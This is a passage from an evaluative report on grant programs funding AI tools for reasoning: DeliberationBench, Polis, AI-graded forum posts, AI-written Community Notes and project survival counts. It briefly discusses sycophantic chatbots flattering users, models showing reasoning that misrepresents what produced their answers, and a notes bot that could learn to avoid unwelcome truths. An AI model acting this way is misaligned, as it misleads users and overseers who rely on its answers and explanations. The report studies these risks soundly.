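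The reply is a stronger defence of finding people than of building tools. A talented grantee who moves on to something better is a success at finding people, but may leave behind a ledger that nobody updates. Cosmos could reduce this problem cheaply by offering second grants to people who connect two existing projects, such as a claim map and a browser extension that displays it.

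## Experiments and surveys that tested the prototypes

Some projects went beyond a demo and ran studies. The largest study, with 4,088 people, was for DeliberationBench, which assesses how AI models influence people's views.

### DeliberationBench: what counts as fair persuasion?

A chatbot that changes someone's mind about taxes may have informed or manipulated them, and people who disagree about taxes will probably disagree about which it did. In *DeliberationBench*, Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx (2026) try to avoid this dispute by comparing the chatbot with the Deliberative Poll, a process they think both sides can accept.

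The political scientist James Fishkin developed Deliberative Polls at Stanford in the 1980s. The organisers ask a random sample of the public what they think of a set of proposals. The participants then read balanced briefing material, discuss the proposals in small groups and question experts who disagree with each other. Finally, they answer the same questions again. The change in the average answer is an estimate of how public opinion would move if everyone had time to think the proposals through.

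Hewitt and colleagues consider this a good standard because people can endorse the process without agreeing on which way opinion should move. Participants also learn facts and hear objections they might have missed, so those who change their minds mostly do so for reasons they accept. The standard isn't perfectly neutral because, as Hewitt and colleagues acknowledge, somebody has to choose what goes into the briefing. A well-run discussion can also leave a group with the wrong answer.

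The experiment used 65 proposals from four American polls held between 2019 and 2023. About half dealt with how chatbots should behave, and the rest with voting, energy, taxes and benefits. Each participant rated the proposals on one topic from 0 to 10, chatted with one of six AI models without knowing which, and rated the proposals again. About three-quarters discussed their topic, for ten minutes on average. The others, the control group, talked about travel.

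To score the models, the researchers calculated chatbot users' average change in opinion on each proposal and checked whether the changes followed the pattern in the polls. Suppose deliberation raised support for nuclear power by 0.8 points, left support for wind power unchanged and lowered support for cash grants by 0.6. If support among chatbot users changed by 0.4, 0 and −0.3, the pattern would match perfectly, although the changes were half as large. If their support rose by 0.4 on all three, there would be no match, even though support for nuclear power rose in both cases.

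The patterns matched to some extent, both for the political proposals (p = 0.02) and for those about chatbots (p = 0.01). If there were no link, a match this close would occur by chance only once or twice in a hundred times. The control group showed no such link, which suggests that the discussions caused it. But the control group was only a third as large as the other group, so its averages were noisier and a weak link would have been harder to see.

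Unlike the polls, the chats did not bring people closer together. The gap between the average Democrat and the average Republican shrank by 0.31 points in the polls but hardly changed after the chats. The overall spread of opinion fell in the polls and rose slightly after the chats, although the difference from the control group could be due to chance (p = 0.07).

Hewitt and colleagues suggest that the models may have told people what they wanted to hear, but they did not test this. A later experiment, *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026), gives some reason to doubt that explanation. Its chatbot gave users more supporting than opposing arguments in 24 of 30 tasks, yet people who had leaned towards a higher choice ended up 11.3% of a standard deviation lower than similar people who had not used it. So a chatbot that tends to support people's views can still moderate them, at least on those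 tasks. Another possible explanation is that someone chatting alone never faces a person who disagrees.

The six models had very similar effects on opinion, but only about 43 people discussed each topic with each model, so the study could easily have missed modest differences. Newer models have since replaced all six, so finding out whether today's models pass would require running the experiment again.

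It is also unclear how much passing the test shows. If a model's political leanings happen to match the direction of the shifts in the polls, the effects of its bias will look like the effects of deliberation. A model could also produce the expected shifts by inventing facts. The paper warns companies not to train models to match the polls, which seems wise because a model could learn to push people towards the expected answers without giving them good reasons. A short quiz on the facts before and after the chat would help show whether participants had learned something or had only been persuaded. Participants were instead asked how accurate the chatbot seemed, which they were in a poor position to judge.

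### Polis 2.0: finding groups in a mostly empty table

In *Polis 2.0*, Kroner Dale, Narayanan and Megill asked Americans what they think about AI. They used quotas to make the sample resemble the country's population, though it had slightly too many Democrats and too few people under 25.

Participants cast 87,317 votes on short statements, an average of 77 each, which implies about 1,130 voters. The team wrote about 150 statements to start the conversation, and participants added about 1,000 more that passed moderation. The average person voted on about 7% of these 1,150 or so statements.

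If the software picked statements at random, two average participants would both have voted on only about five of them. That is too few to compare the two directly, but the software can compare each of them with everyone else. If people who want labels on AI-made posts usually also want limits on surveillance, a person's vote on one statement gives a clue about their view on the other. *Sparse Matrix*, a page by the Computational Democracy Project, the organisation behind Polis, explains that missing votes don't prevent the software from finding patterns.

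Small, Bjorkegren and colleagues (2021), in *Polis*, describe how the original version of the software does this:

1. It makes a table with a row for each person and a column for each statement. Agreeing counts as +1, disagreeing as −1 and passing as 0.
2. It fills each gap with the average vote on that statement, and drops anyone who voted on fewer than seven.
3. It reduces the table to a two-dimensional map with principal component analysis, a method that finds the directions in which people's votes differ most. People who vote alike end up close together.
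4. It moves people outwards, because filling gaps with averages makes those who voted on few statements look more moderate than they are. The software multiplies each person's distance from the centre by the square root of the number of statements divided by the number that person voted on. For someone who voted on 77 of 1,150, this is √(1,150 ÷ 77), or about 3.9.
5. It tries dividing the map into two, three, four or five groups, and keeps the number that gives the tightest and best-separated groups.

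In the AI survey, the software found a group of 773 people and a group of 273. The larger group had a higher share of Democrats and independents and was keen on regulation. People in the smaller group were more often Republican, more optimistic about AI and somewhat more worried about government overreach.

To find points of agreement, Polis estimates the share of each group that agrees with a statement and multiplies the shares together. These two invented statements show why it doesn't just count votes:

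| Statement | Larger group agrees | Smaller group agrees | Everyone | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The government should license all AI companies | 90% | 20% | 72% | 0.18 |
| Websites should label AI-made pictures | 70% | 70% | 70% | 0.49 |

The first statement has slightly more support overall, but the second scores much higher because both groups back it. This scoring protects the smaller group from being outvoted, provided the estimates of each group's support are good. A typical statement received about 76 votes, of which perhaps 20 came from the smaller group. If 14 of those 20 agreed, the group's true support could be from about 48% to 85%.

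The software shows some statements, including those that look popular, more often than others, so the leading ones probably received more votes than average. Even so, some of the top statements out of 1,150 will have ranked highly partly by luck. The team could check by asking a new sample of people to vote on all of the top 20.

The method has other weaknesses. *Computational Challenges in Scaling Democratic Deliberation* (2026) points out that principal component analysis was not designed for yes-or-no votes, and that some people may be placed in a group whose centre is far from their own position. In *It Takes Three to Converse*, Gelauff (2026) studied 119 Polis conversations and found that nobody could reproduce the software's groups from the exported votes, partly because each calculation starts from the results of the previous one. Gelauff recommends that organisers do their own analysis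 once voting has closed.

The software also always reports at least two groups, so its finding that Americans fall into two camps on AI is weak evidence of a real divide. The differences between the camps may still be informative.

Both groups agreed, among other things, that social media sites should label AI-made posts and that children should learn to think for themselves before using AI. They also agreed that AI "must be regulated to prevent misuse, protect privacy, and ensure ethical development". Few people support misuse, so this agreement is less useful to a legislator than agreement on a specific rule, such as the labelling requirement, which could be made into law.

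Other methods may summarise opinion better than Polis. Gelauff cites a 2024 randomised trial by Venkat in which people felt better represented by a summary from a voting-theory algorithm than by one from Polis. Feeling represented is a reasonable goal for this kind of tool, but it is different from reasoning well.

### Epistemic Evals: can a model grade an argument?

Brooks, Alejandro Botas and Robert Gordon used posts on the Effective Altruism Forum to explore how AI might assess the quality of online writing. Botas gave a language model every fourth post since the start of 2024, along with a grading guide and context from related earlier posts. The model graded each post from 1 to 10 on qualities such as how sound its reasoning was, how it used evidence and how easy it was to follow. Botas left out accuracy because it was hard to define in a way a model could apply, so a clear, well-argued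 post could get a high grade even if its central number was wrong.

To test the grades, Botas compared them with karma, the score that forum readers give a post by voting. The grades were closer to karma when the model was more capable or the instructions were more careful. Botas concluded that the grades capture real quality to some extent, but accepted that karma is a flawed measure of it.

The results also fit a less encouraging explanation, that better models are better at recognising what the forum likes. Readers may vote for a confident tone, a fashionable topic or a familiar author, and a model can detect all of these. Botas also had the model rate each author's fame, which correlated somewhat more with quality than with attention-seeking features. He thought this was perhaps reassuring about the forum, but it would also happen if the model gave well-known authors better grades for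 the same work. Regrading the posts with names and other clues removed would help show which is true.

*The Illusion of Robustness* (Zhang, Koyejo and Yang, 2026) found that adding irrelevant text can flip a model's individual predictions even when overall accuracy looks stable. The same could happen here if the earlier posts supplied as context aren't relevant. One post's grade might go from 5 to 8 and another's from 8 to 5 while the overall match with karma barely changes, so correlations like those Botas reports can't reveal the problem. The direct test is to grade each post several times with different unrelated posts attached, then report how far its grade typically moves.

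This matters more for a writer than for someone studying the whole forum, because random errors mostly cancel out over many posts. Gordon has already applied the work in Winnow, a tool that gives writers feedback from people and AIs. It now has a template with five AI reviewers, based on qualities that were associated with higher karma. Following their advice may improve a writer's argument, or it may only make the post sound more like what the forum already rewards.

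Botas thought the best check would be to have philosophers grade the same posts. *Comparing LLM and human reviews of social science research* describes a similar project for research papers, which compares models' reviews with those of experts paid by The Unjournal, an organisation that commissions evaluations of research. Experts also disagree with one another, so a fair comparison would test whether a model differs from an expert more than two experts differ from each other.

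### Published papers by Cosmos grantees

When it announced its 2026 grants, the Cosmos Institute said that earlier grantees' research had appeared at ICML and COLM, two AI conferences, and at IEEE, an engineering association, and that medical trials had used some of it. The announcement does not name the COLM paper or the trials, so readers can't tell from it whether either concerned human reasoning. Elsewhere, the institute identifies the ICML paper as the work on prompt injection, which is about the security of AI models.

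The IEEE paper came out of Caitlin Morris's MoSaIC and is much closer to this report's subject. According to the Cosmos Institute, MoSaIC combines AI analysis of conversations with evaluation by human experts. It maps when learners ask questions, challenge each other or discover something together, which they may do less when each studies alone with an AI tutor. The work also led to a paper at a conference on collaborative learning and became part of Morris's doctorate at the MIT Media Lab.

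MoSaIC is mainly a way to measure learning, so other grantees could use it to test their tools. For example, it might show whether students challenge each other less often after a school introduces an AI tutor. But a group that argues more doesn't necessarily reach better conclusions, so a researcher would still have to test what the students had learned.

Giovanni Occhipinti studied whether people can trust the reasoning that an AI model shows them. Many models write out their steps before answering, but these steps don't always reflect what produced the answer. Occhipinti gave models prompts that induce misleading explanations, had another AI label the results, and trained small programs called probes to detect misleading explanations from the model's internal activity. The Cosmos Institute reports that the probes were over 90% accurate and that adjusting the model's activity restored readable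 reasoning in up to 46% of cases. ICLR, another AI conference, accepted the paper for a talk in 2026.

If the 90% means agreement with the AI's labels, the probes will have learned the AI's mistakes too. A reliable probe would still be valuable, because someone who checks an AI's explanation gains little if the explanation is false. Its warnings might not lead people to make better decisions, though, and some people might ignore them.

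### Did anyone reason better?

| Study | What it measured |
|---|---|
| DeliberationBench | Whether chatting with an AI moves average opinion as group deliberation does |
| Polis 2.0 | What people think about AI, and where groups agree |
| Epistemic Evals | Whether an AI's grades match readers' votes |
| MoSaIC | How people interact while learning |
| Occhipinti's probes | Whether an AI's explanation matches its internal activity |

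None of these studies measured whether people reasoned better with a tool than without it. DeliberationBench came closest, because it assigned people at random and recorded how their opinions changed, but a change of opinion can be an improvement or a mistake. The test of the hackathon's paper-error detector examined only the software.

This is partly because most of the studies had other aims. Polis 2.0's makers, for example, wanted to find out what Americans think, so it would be unfair to call it a failure for not improving anyone's logic. The gap is more serious for tools meant mainly to make people think better, such as Consider and Authorship AI, because their makers have so far reported only experts' reactions or early users' impressions.

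Researchers outside these programs have used better measures. In *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026), people tried to discover a rule while getting feedback from a chatbot. The researchers recorded whether each person found the rule and how much their confidence changed. Because the task had a correct answer, they could distinguish people who had learned something from people who had only become more certain.

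Everyday judgments rarely have known correct answers, but researchers can sometimes compare them with outsiders' opinions. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) reports two experiments on interpersonal conflicts, with 1,604 participants in total. In cases where outsiders generally thought the participant's side was in the wrong, participants who received flattering AI replies rated themselves as more in the right. The outsiders could be mistaken, but this comparison is much closer to measuring judgment than asking people whether they liked the conversation.

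How much people like a tool can be an especially misleading measure of its effect. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026), participants preferred the AI's advice to a human's, but neither changed their behaviour when their choices affected their reward. A satisfaction survey alone would have given the tool's maker a very favourable result.

### A trial that would settle it for Priori

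Priori shows people the choices behind an AI's answer, which should help them notice when those choices don't suit them. This clear intended effect makes it a good candidate for a proper trial. Cathy Fang, the grantee helping Priori's maker study it, led the first randomised trial of how chatbots affect their users' psychological and social lives, according to the Cosmos Institute.

The trial would need problems in which following the AI is sometimes right and sometimes wrong. Suppose an AI recommends the investment with the highest average return. This is good advice for someone saving for retirement in 30 years, but bad advice for someone who needs the money for a house deposit next year and can't afford to lose any of it. Participants would read about one of these people, see the AI's recommendation and decide what the person should do. Independent experts would answer each problem beforehand,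 and the researchers would drop any on which the experts disagreed.

The researchers would randomly assign participants to three groups. One would use Priori, and another would see the same AI answers in an ordinary chat window. The third would use the ordinary chat window with a one-line reminder to check what the AI had assumed. Without this third group, the researchers couldn't tell whether Priori's controls helped or whether people only needed the reminder.

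The main result should be the share of correct decisions across both kinds of problem. Suppose people using the ordinary chat accept 90% of good advice but reject only 30% of bad advice, so they are right 60% of the time if the two are equally common. If Priori gets them to reject 50% of bad advice and they still accept 90% of good advice, they will be right 70% of the time. But if it also makes them so suspicious that they accept only 70% of good advice, they will be back at 60%. Both outcomes would count as successes if the study measured only how often people overruled the AI.

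Participants should also say how confident they are in each decision, since a tool that makes people more certain of wrong answers does harm. A week or two later, they should solve new problems with the ordinary chat window. If the Priori group still does better, its members have learned to question an AI's assumptions for themselves, which is what Cosmos most wants. If the advantage disappears, Priori may still be useful, but more as an aid while people are using it than as training.

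If each person answered only one problem, the trial would need about 360 people per group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 60% to 70% in correct answers. Giving each person several problems would reduce that number. Paying 1,080 people $12 an hour for a half-hour session and a 15-minute follow-up would cost about $9,700 before fees, just under the usual limit for a Cosmos grant. Writing good problems and recruiting experts would add to the cost, but a funder that supports dozens of tools at a time could probably afford the trial, and could reuse the problems to test several of them.

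Many of the decisions Priori is meant to help with have no answer that experts could agree on, because they depend on what the user values. In a test of these decisions, participants could write down their priorities before seeing any advice. People who didn't know which tool each participant had used could then judge whether the final decision fitted those priorities. Some participants will change their priorities for good reasons after reading the AI's answer, so the researchers should ask them to explain any change rather than count it as a mistake.

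## AI-written Community Notes and other tools in public use

Unlike those experiments, records of public use cover people who came across a tool in ordinary life rather than at a researcher's request. Among the projects these programs funded, the most informative record is for a bot that Nathan Young and Robert Gordon built during the FLF fellowship. It writes Community Notes, the corrections that appear under posts on X once raters who usually disagree find them helpful.

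### How X decides which notes to show

Volunteers rate each proposed note as helpful, somewhat helpful or not helpful, which count as 1, 0.5 and 0. If X simply averaged these ratings, whichever political side had more raters would decide. In Asterisk's *The Making of Community Notes*, one of the system's makers explains that from the beginning they wanted notes that people across the political spectrum would find helpful. X therefore fits a model to everyone's ratings at once. Its documentation gives the predicted rating for one person and one note as:

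predicted rating = μ + iᵤ + iₙ + (fᵤ × fₙ)

The first term, μ, is a baseline for all ratings, iᵤ is how generous this rater tends to be, and iₙ is the note's general helpfulness. The rater's and the note's positions on a scale of viewpoints are fᵤ and fₙ, which the software infers from past ratings without asking about anyone's politics. In practice, the scale runs roughly from left (negative) to right (positive). When the rater and the note lean the same way, the product of fᵤ and fₙ is positive, which raises the predicted rating. Partisan enthusiasm is therefore counted in that product rather than in iₙ, which normally must reach 0.40 for X to show the note.

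Suppose 80 left-leaning raters (fᵤ = −1) and 20 right-leaning ones (fᵤ = +1) rate two notes, and that μ + iᵤ is 0.3 for all of them:

| | Left's average rating | Right's average rating | Simple average | iₙ | fₙ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Note A | 1.0 | 0.2 | 0.84 | 0.30 | −0.40 |
| Note B | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.78 | 0.45 | −0.05 |

For Note A, the model predicts 0.3 + 0.30 + 0.40 = 1.0 from the left and 0.3 + 0.30 − 0.40 = 0.2 from the right. Note A has the higher simple average, but X would show only Note B.

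The example leaves out a penalty that pulls every score towards zero. *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild* (Li and Bakker, 2026) explains that this penalty affects notes with few ratings the most. A note effectively needs about ten ratings before X will show it, and most never receive that many. Fortune (2025) reported that more than 90% of notes are never published.

### How the bot writes a note

The process begins when enough X users ask for a note on a post. Nathan Young writes in *World's First AI Community Note* (2025) that X passed only a very small share of these posts to the bot, partly because AI writing was still a test feature and partly because the bot was "mediocre".

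The bot first sends the post to Perplexity's Sonar Pro, a model that searches the web and summarises the results with citations. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 then decides whether the post needs a correction and, if so, drafts one. X limits notes to 280 characters and requires a link to a source. Because language models often make up web addresses, the software opens the link and has Claude check that the page supports the note.

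Claude then rejects the note if the post was sarcastic or rhetorical, if the note mostly agrees with the post, or if the note says that something did not happen. Young added these three filters after the bot had shown "far too many mediocre/bad notes".

An example in the bot's instructions shows why the last filter is there. In late August 2025, a post suggested that President Trump might have died. A good note would say that Reuters had reported Trump golfing on 29 August and link to the report, but would not call the rumour false, because the model has seen only a few search results and they can't support that claim. Young found it very difficult to stop the bot from calling claims false. The rule also makes invented events harder to correct, because there may be no report that contradicts them.

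X has since set formal entry rules for AI writers. *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (Miller, Baxter and colleagues, 2026) describes them. A new AI writer must pass checks on 50 notes before it can publish any. For instance, at least 95% of the notes must have working links. After that, its daily limit depends on its hit rate, which is the number of its notes that X shows minus the number that raters reject, divided by the total. A writer with 15 notes shown and 5 rejected out of 100 has a hit rate of 10% and can submit 50 notes a day, while a writer with a hit rate of 20% can submit 500.

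### 700,000 views

Young reported that people had seen the bot's notes more than 700,000 times in three weeks. Another account of the project gives a total of about 2.5 million views. That total is plausible, since the bot would have reached it in about 11 weeks at the early pace, but Young's post doesn't confirm it. In the post, Young didn't say how many notes were submitted or approved, only that there had been "several other successful notes" after the first, so one note on a very popular post could account for most of the views.

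The post also says that an engineer at X credited the bot with the first AI-written note to win approval. This seems right for notes submitted through X's official route for AI writers, which admitted its first writer on 2 September 2025. Cruder automation predates that route. Fortune described a bot-like account that had submitted more than 43,000 warnings about crypto scams since 2021, of which X showed 3.1%.

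A view means that X displayed the note to someone, who may have scrolled past it. The count doesn't measure whether people read the note, believed it or judged the next post better. It can also understate a note's success, because a note that persuades people not to share a post reduces its own audience. Nor does it account for what would have happened without the bot, since a volunteer might have written a similar note an hour later.

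It is also unclear how much difference the funding made. Young doubted that the work would have happened without money from FLF and from Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who funds work on AI risk. But X itself opened the route for AI-written notes, and Miller and colleagues report that 32 AI accounts had used it to publish notes for rating by mid-2026. AI-written notes would almost certainly exist without the fellowship. The grant probably bought an early working example with public code, which is useful but much less than readers might infer from the 700,000 views.

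### Are AI-written notes better?

No study evaluates Young and Gordon's bot separately, but several compare AI writers in general with human ones. The early results were mixed. Mantzarlis (2025), in *An AI bot is now the top contributor to Community Notes*, found that an AI account called Zesty Walnut Grackle had submitted 1,143 notes since September, and raters found 174 of them (15%) helpful. The runner-up, a human, had 105 helpful notes out of 443 (24%), and another person had 53 out of 69 (77%).

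By March 2026 the AI writers looked better. *AI Writers on Community Notes*, from the free-market think tank R Street Institute, covers 31,464 AI notes over seven months. X showed 18.0% of them, compared with 8.9% of human notes. Among notes that received a final verdict either way, raters found 88.8% of the AI notes and 68.5% of the human notes helpful. AI notes needed about 304 ratings for each success, compared with 908 for human notes, which matters because volunteers' time is scarce.

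The comparison favors AI writers, however, because they work from lists of posts that users have already flagged. People can write about any post, including obscure ones that hardly anyone will rate. The choice of posts may explain much of the gap.

Li and Bakker dealt with this by comparing notes on the same posts. From November 2025 to January 2026, their own AI writer published 1,614 notes, which they compared with 1,332 human notes using ratings from 42,521 people. This time the raw result favored the human notes, with X showing 18% of them and 13% of the AI notes. But when a post had both, the human note usually came first and so had longer to collect ratings.

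To remove that advantage, the researchers recalculated the scores using only people who had rated every note on a post. The AI notes then averaged 0.21 and the human notes 0.18, a small difference but one unlikely to be due to chance. When one person rated both an AI note and a human note on the same post, they gave both the same rating 71% of the time. In the remaining cases, they preferred the AI note 54% of the time.

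Raters seem to find AI notes at least as good as typical human notes, and probably slightly better. They more often credited AI notes with good sources and neutral language, but also complained more often that a note wasn't needed, usually because the model had taken a joke or an opinion literally. R Street describes a bot that correctly identified where a meme character came from but missed that the post was a joke. Young's sarcasm filter was supposed to fix this weakness.

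In February 2026, X introduced *Collaborative Notes*, a feature in which an AI drafts a note and revises it as contributors rate it and suggest changes. *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes* (2026) examines whether the revisions make notes more helpful.

### Early and late notes

The best evidence that notes change behaviour comes from studies, mostly of human-written notes, that measured sharing. Slaughter and colleagues (2025), cited by Miller and colleagues, found that reposts fell by 46% after a note appeared. Chuai and colleagues estimated that notes reduced the spread of misleading posts by an average of 62%.

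A note can't undo earlier reposts. If it appears after a post has had half the reposts it would otherwise get, a 46% fall in the rest reduces the total by 23%. If it appears after 80% of them, the total falls by only about 9%.

AI-written notes can appear many hours after a post, although speed was one of Young's main reasons for using AI. In June 2026, the median post was ten hours old when it reached the smallest of X's lists for AI writers, the only one open to newcomers. In R Street's data, AI notes then took a median of six hours to get a verdict. A new bot's correction could therefore easily arrive 16 hours after the post, even if the bot wrote it immediately. Writers with good records can use larger lists, and the median post on the largest is about three hours old.

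This helps X's own bot, the Community Writer, which had the first surviving note on 60% of the posts where it and another writer both proposed one. Miller and colleagues, who work on Community Notes, also report that X was showing 86% more notes a day by September 2026 than before AI writers were introduced. Of the posts with an approved note in June, 42% had no note from a human. Some of that is extra coverage, but some people may have held back because an AI had already written a note.

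### Will people trust a fact-check by an AI?

A reader of Forethought's newsletter asked whether people would trust the models behind AI reasoning tools not to be subtly biased. The reply agreed that trust was important and suggested testing models and fixing any problems. The reader also thought testing mattered, but worried more that even if the tools were perfectly fair, half of the public would see them as biased to the left and the other half to the right. The reader therefore proposed building a new model with fully public training data.

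Li, De and colleagues (2025) argue in *Scaling human judgment in Community Notes with LLMs* that AI can write notes without losing the public's trust as long as people with different views decide which ones to show. Nobody then has to trust the model, because a slanted note should fail to get support from people on the other side.

The ratings partly support this. X labels AI notes, so raters can tell what they are reading, and many still approve of them. R Street found that X showed 15.8% of AI notes on politics, compared with 5.7% of human ones. In Li and Bakker's data, neutral raters scored AI notes about 0.10 higher than human notes on the scale from 0 to 1, and left-leaning raters did much the same. But right-leaning raters scored them only about 0.01 higher, and the study's main model implies that people far enough to the right would score them lower than human notes.

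That could reflect distrust of AI or distrust of the sources. The bot cited Reuters, the BBC and the fact-checking site Snopes far more often than human writers did. An experiment could separate these explanations by showing people identical notes with and without the AI label. It should include ordinary users as well as volunteer raters, who may be unusually open to being corrected.

The raters do catch errors. *X Is Using AI Fact-Checkers* (Columbia Journalism Review, 2025) describes a bot that treated Trump's presidency as having ended for good in 2021, and raters kept its note from appearing. They also never approved a note by Zesty Walnut Grackle that wrongly dated a video of an October 2025 protest in Boston to 2017. Screenshots of that draft spread anyway, and Senator Ted Cruz based a since-deleted post on it. The raters' decisions affect what X displays under a post but can't stop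 people from copying a draft.

People can also organise against a note. CJR found a Telegram channel that asked its more than 160,000 subscribers to rate a note as unhelpful, and the note lost its approval about a day after the channel's original post. The scoring model may make this easier than necessary. Goyal, Arora and Goel (2026) point out in *Quality-Sensitive Matrix Factorization for Community Notes* that the model gives all raters equal influence after accounting for ideology, regardless of how well they judge notes.

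A different gap worries me more. Raters judge each note but have little control over which posts the bots choose. A bot that corrected only one party's exaggerations could write accurate notes that both sides approved, and still leave readers thinking that only one party exaggerates. This matters more as fewer writers produce more of the notes. Indicator, a publication about digital deception, found that eight AI accounts wrote 50.3% of the visible notes in the first three weeks of May 2026. X set up the system so that the company would not have to decide what was true. Its users still make the final decision, but X's own bot wrote 52% of the visible notes in June.

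That software also learns from past ratings what people tend to find helpful. This should make its notes clearer and better sourced, but the software could also learn to avoid true statements that one side dislikes. The studies above mostly measure approval, so they wouldn't detect this. Somebody would have to have experts judge which notes were true in a random sample of approved and rejected AI notes.

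Publishing how a bot works helps with some of these problems. Young and Gordon released their code, and Poynter's *Watching a bot attempt to fact-check* follows another AI writer step by step. If developers also published the posts their bots reviewed but did not correct, outsiders could look for a political pattern.

### Open Note Network, Sentinel and the rest

Steve Isley, another FLF fellow, worked on Open Note Network, a variant of AI-written notes. Longterm Wiki gives no count of the network's notes or users, so nobody can yet compare it with the bots on X. Young also hoped to bring X's scoring method to other social networks.

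Any project that does this will find raters harder to get than notes. R Street's data from X included 35.5 million ratings. A new network would start with none. Without a history of disagreements, the model can't determine whether two people who like a note usually disagree. A small network could ask raters about their politics at first, though some would lie.

Sentinel, Nuño Sempere's team, publishes a weekly roundup of global risks with its forecasters' probabilities. Longterm Wiki doesn't list its readership, but that would be a poor measure of its value, because a warning service could be worth funding even with few readers if one of them ran a health ministry. Better measures would be whether events that Sentinel gave a 10% chance happened about one time in ten, and how often it reported a danger before newspapers did. The catastrophes it most wants to catch are too rare to score this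 way, but its record on smaller events would give readers some idea of how seriously to take its warnings.

Few other projects have figures from outside users. Confidence Interval's testers and the voters in the Polis 2.0 survey were taking part in trials, so their participation shows that people can use these tools when asked, but not that anyone would seek them out.

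## How many projects survived

None of the four programs appears to have published a full count of the projects still going. Outsiders can make a rough count for three groups: the nine projects judged at the 2025 hackathon, the 25 from the FLF fellowship, and the 27 in Cosmos's first truth-seeking cohort. Only a few of these 61 projects can be confirmed as still going, and the status of most is unknown.

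The programs also had different goals. Austin Chen told hackathon participants that their projects didn't have to last beyond the day. The Cosmos Institute asked its winners for a prototype within 90 days. The Future of Life Foundation called its program an "incubator fellowship", so it is fair to judge it by whether it produced lasting organisations, though that standard would be harsh for the hackathon.

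### Four levels of survival

The count uses four levels and takes 5 December 2026 as its date:

- Reachable: a stranger can open the tool, its code or what it produced.
- Changed recently: the makers have released a new version, new data or new results since 5 June 2026.
- Used by outsiders: people use it who neither made it nor took part in a test of it.
- Funded: an organisation with money is supporting further work on it.

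These levels don't form a strict ladder. A funded team may be working in private, and an abandoned tool may still have users.

The low figure for each level counts only projects that a published account places at that level. The account must date from after 3 October 2025, when the fellowship ended, or from after 5 June 2026 for recent changes. The high figure adds every project whose state is unknown. The count relies on published accounts, not on opening every link, so "unknown" projects are unchecked and may still work. A project in the "reachable" row may have gone offline since it was last described.

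| Level | Hackathon (9) | FLF fellowship (25) | Cosmos cohort (27) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reachable | 0–9 | 9–25 | 0–27 |
| Changed recently | 0–9 | 0–25 | 0–27 |
| Used by outsiders | 0–9 | 0–25 | 0–27 |
| Funded | 0–9 | 3–25 | 0–27 |

The ranges in the table are too wide to rank the programs. FLF's low estimates are higher partly because its projects are better documented. Longterm Wiki described the FLF fellows' projects four months after the fellowship ended, and nobody did the same for the hackathon. The programs also ended at different times: the hackathon about 21 months ago, the fellowship 14 months ago, and the Cosmos cohort's 90 days roughly a year ago. A fair comparison would check every project the same length of time after its program ended.

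The funders could replace most of these ranges with real numbers by asking the makers of all 61 projects four yes-or-no questions each. Collecting those 244 answers seems a small job next to the cost of the programs.

Manifund linked to code, a demo, slides or a prompt for six of the nine hackathon projects. For the other three, Gustavo Lacerda's browser extension, Raymond Arnold's logging tools and David Nachman's Squaretable, it provided only a description and a recording, though Arnold invited people to write in and try his tools. Squaretable was one of the three winners, so even winning projects weren't always available for others to use or build on.

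Three of the six had a demo that ran in a browser. Such demos tend not to last, because somebody has to keep paying for the model and replace it when the company retires it. Code lasts longer but is useful mainly to programmers. What later happened to the nine has not been traced. Oliver Habryka's prompt comes closest to having a known outcome. Within months he no longer found it very helpful, but other people may still use it.

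The fellowship's nine reachable projects are DeliberationBench, Polis 2.0, Sentinel, Chord, Updraft, Pivotal, Evidentry, Deliberation Markets and Deep Future. Confidence Interval and the bot that writes Community Notes probably belong on the list, but their makers' accounts of them date from 2025 and may predate the cutoff.

The other 14 are untraced. Nine of them had only a talk or a description to begin with, so at most 16 of the 25 projects could realistically have survived, unless the makers of those nine built something the wiki doesn't list.

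No fellowship project has had confirmed outside use since the program ended. The bot comes closest. If the higher estimate of its views is right and it kept up its early pace, it was still running in November 2025. Polis has had many outside users, but it had them before the fellowship.

**The Cosmos cohort.** Two of the 27, Authorship AI and Brandon Duderstadt's language model TLM-1, reached a working version, although it is unclear whether strangers can still open either. The other 25 are untraced:

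- Tools for arguing, reading or writing: Argument Debugger, BotBicker, BridgingBot, Concept Tracer, Effortful, Index Network, Metalens, Policy Explorer, Procedural Knowledge Libraries, Remarker, Socratic Mirror, Socratica, SPACE Terminal.
- Tests of AI models and research on them: CoTShield, Identifying AI Politics, Improving AI Explanation, Language Evolution in AI Societies, Martingale Training, Perplex, Probing AI Truth-telling, Reward Hacking Benchmark, The Automated Philosopher, Truth Terminal, TruthLens, When Reasoning Fails.

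At least one grantee in this cohort, the Jasmine who now works on prompt injection, has moved on to something else.

### The known continuations

The Cosmos Institute has reported on two ventures, both from outside that cohort. When it announced its 2026 grants, it said that Paul de Font-Reaulx had recently co-founded Sophron Research, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and that Cheng-Wei Hu's learning app, Wondering, had reached number two on Product Hunt.

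Cosmos had announced about 105 projects before that cohort, so the two ventures are about 2% of them. The true share may be higher, because the announcement gave the two as examples. A funder is also much more likely to hear about a launch than about a project that its maker quietly dropped.

Wondering's ranking shows that the app attracted attention when it launched, but not that people kept learning from it. It is unclear how much of Wondering comes from Hu's tool for turning texts into diagrams, the project that Cosmos paid for. Sophron's connection to its founder's earlier work is clearer, since DeliberationBench is itself an evaluation of AI models, but the announcement doesn't give Sophron's budget, staff or results.

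The clearest named continuation of a project from the twelve-week fellowship is Sylience, which grew out of Chord, Alex Bleakley's tool for running parallel conversations in a meeting. It is unclear who pays for Sylience or how many groups use it, so the table lists Chord only as reachable.

Someone speaking for FLF told a reader of Forethought's newsletter that several projects from 2025 were continuing, in several cases with FLF's support, but didn't name them. The table counts "several" as at least three, which gives the only low figure above zero in its last row.

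FLF's support is a good sign, since its staff had watched the fellows work for twelve weeks and knew much more than an outside donor would. But a project that survives on money from its original funder has not yet convinced anyone else. A grant from a second funder, or paying customers, would be stronger evidence.

HowTruthful, from the 2026 contest, has better-documented recent activity than any of the 61. Lewis described new features in November 2026, four months after the contest closed. But Lewis was already developing the site before the contest and might well have continued without a prize.

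### One success and several funders

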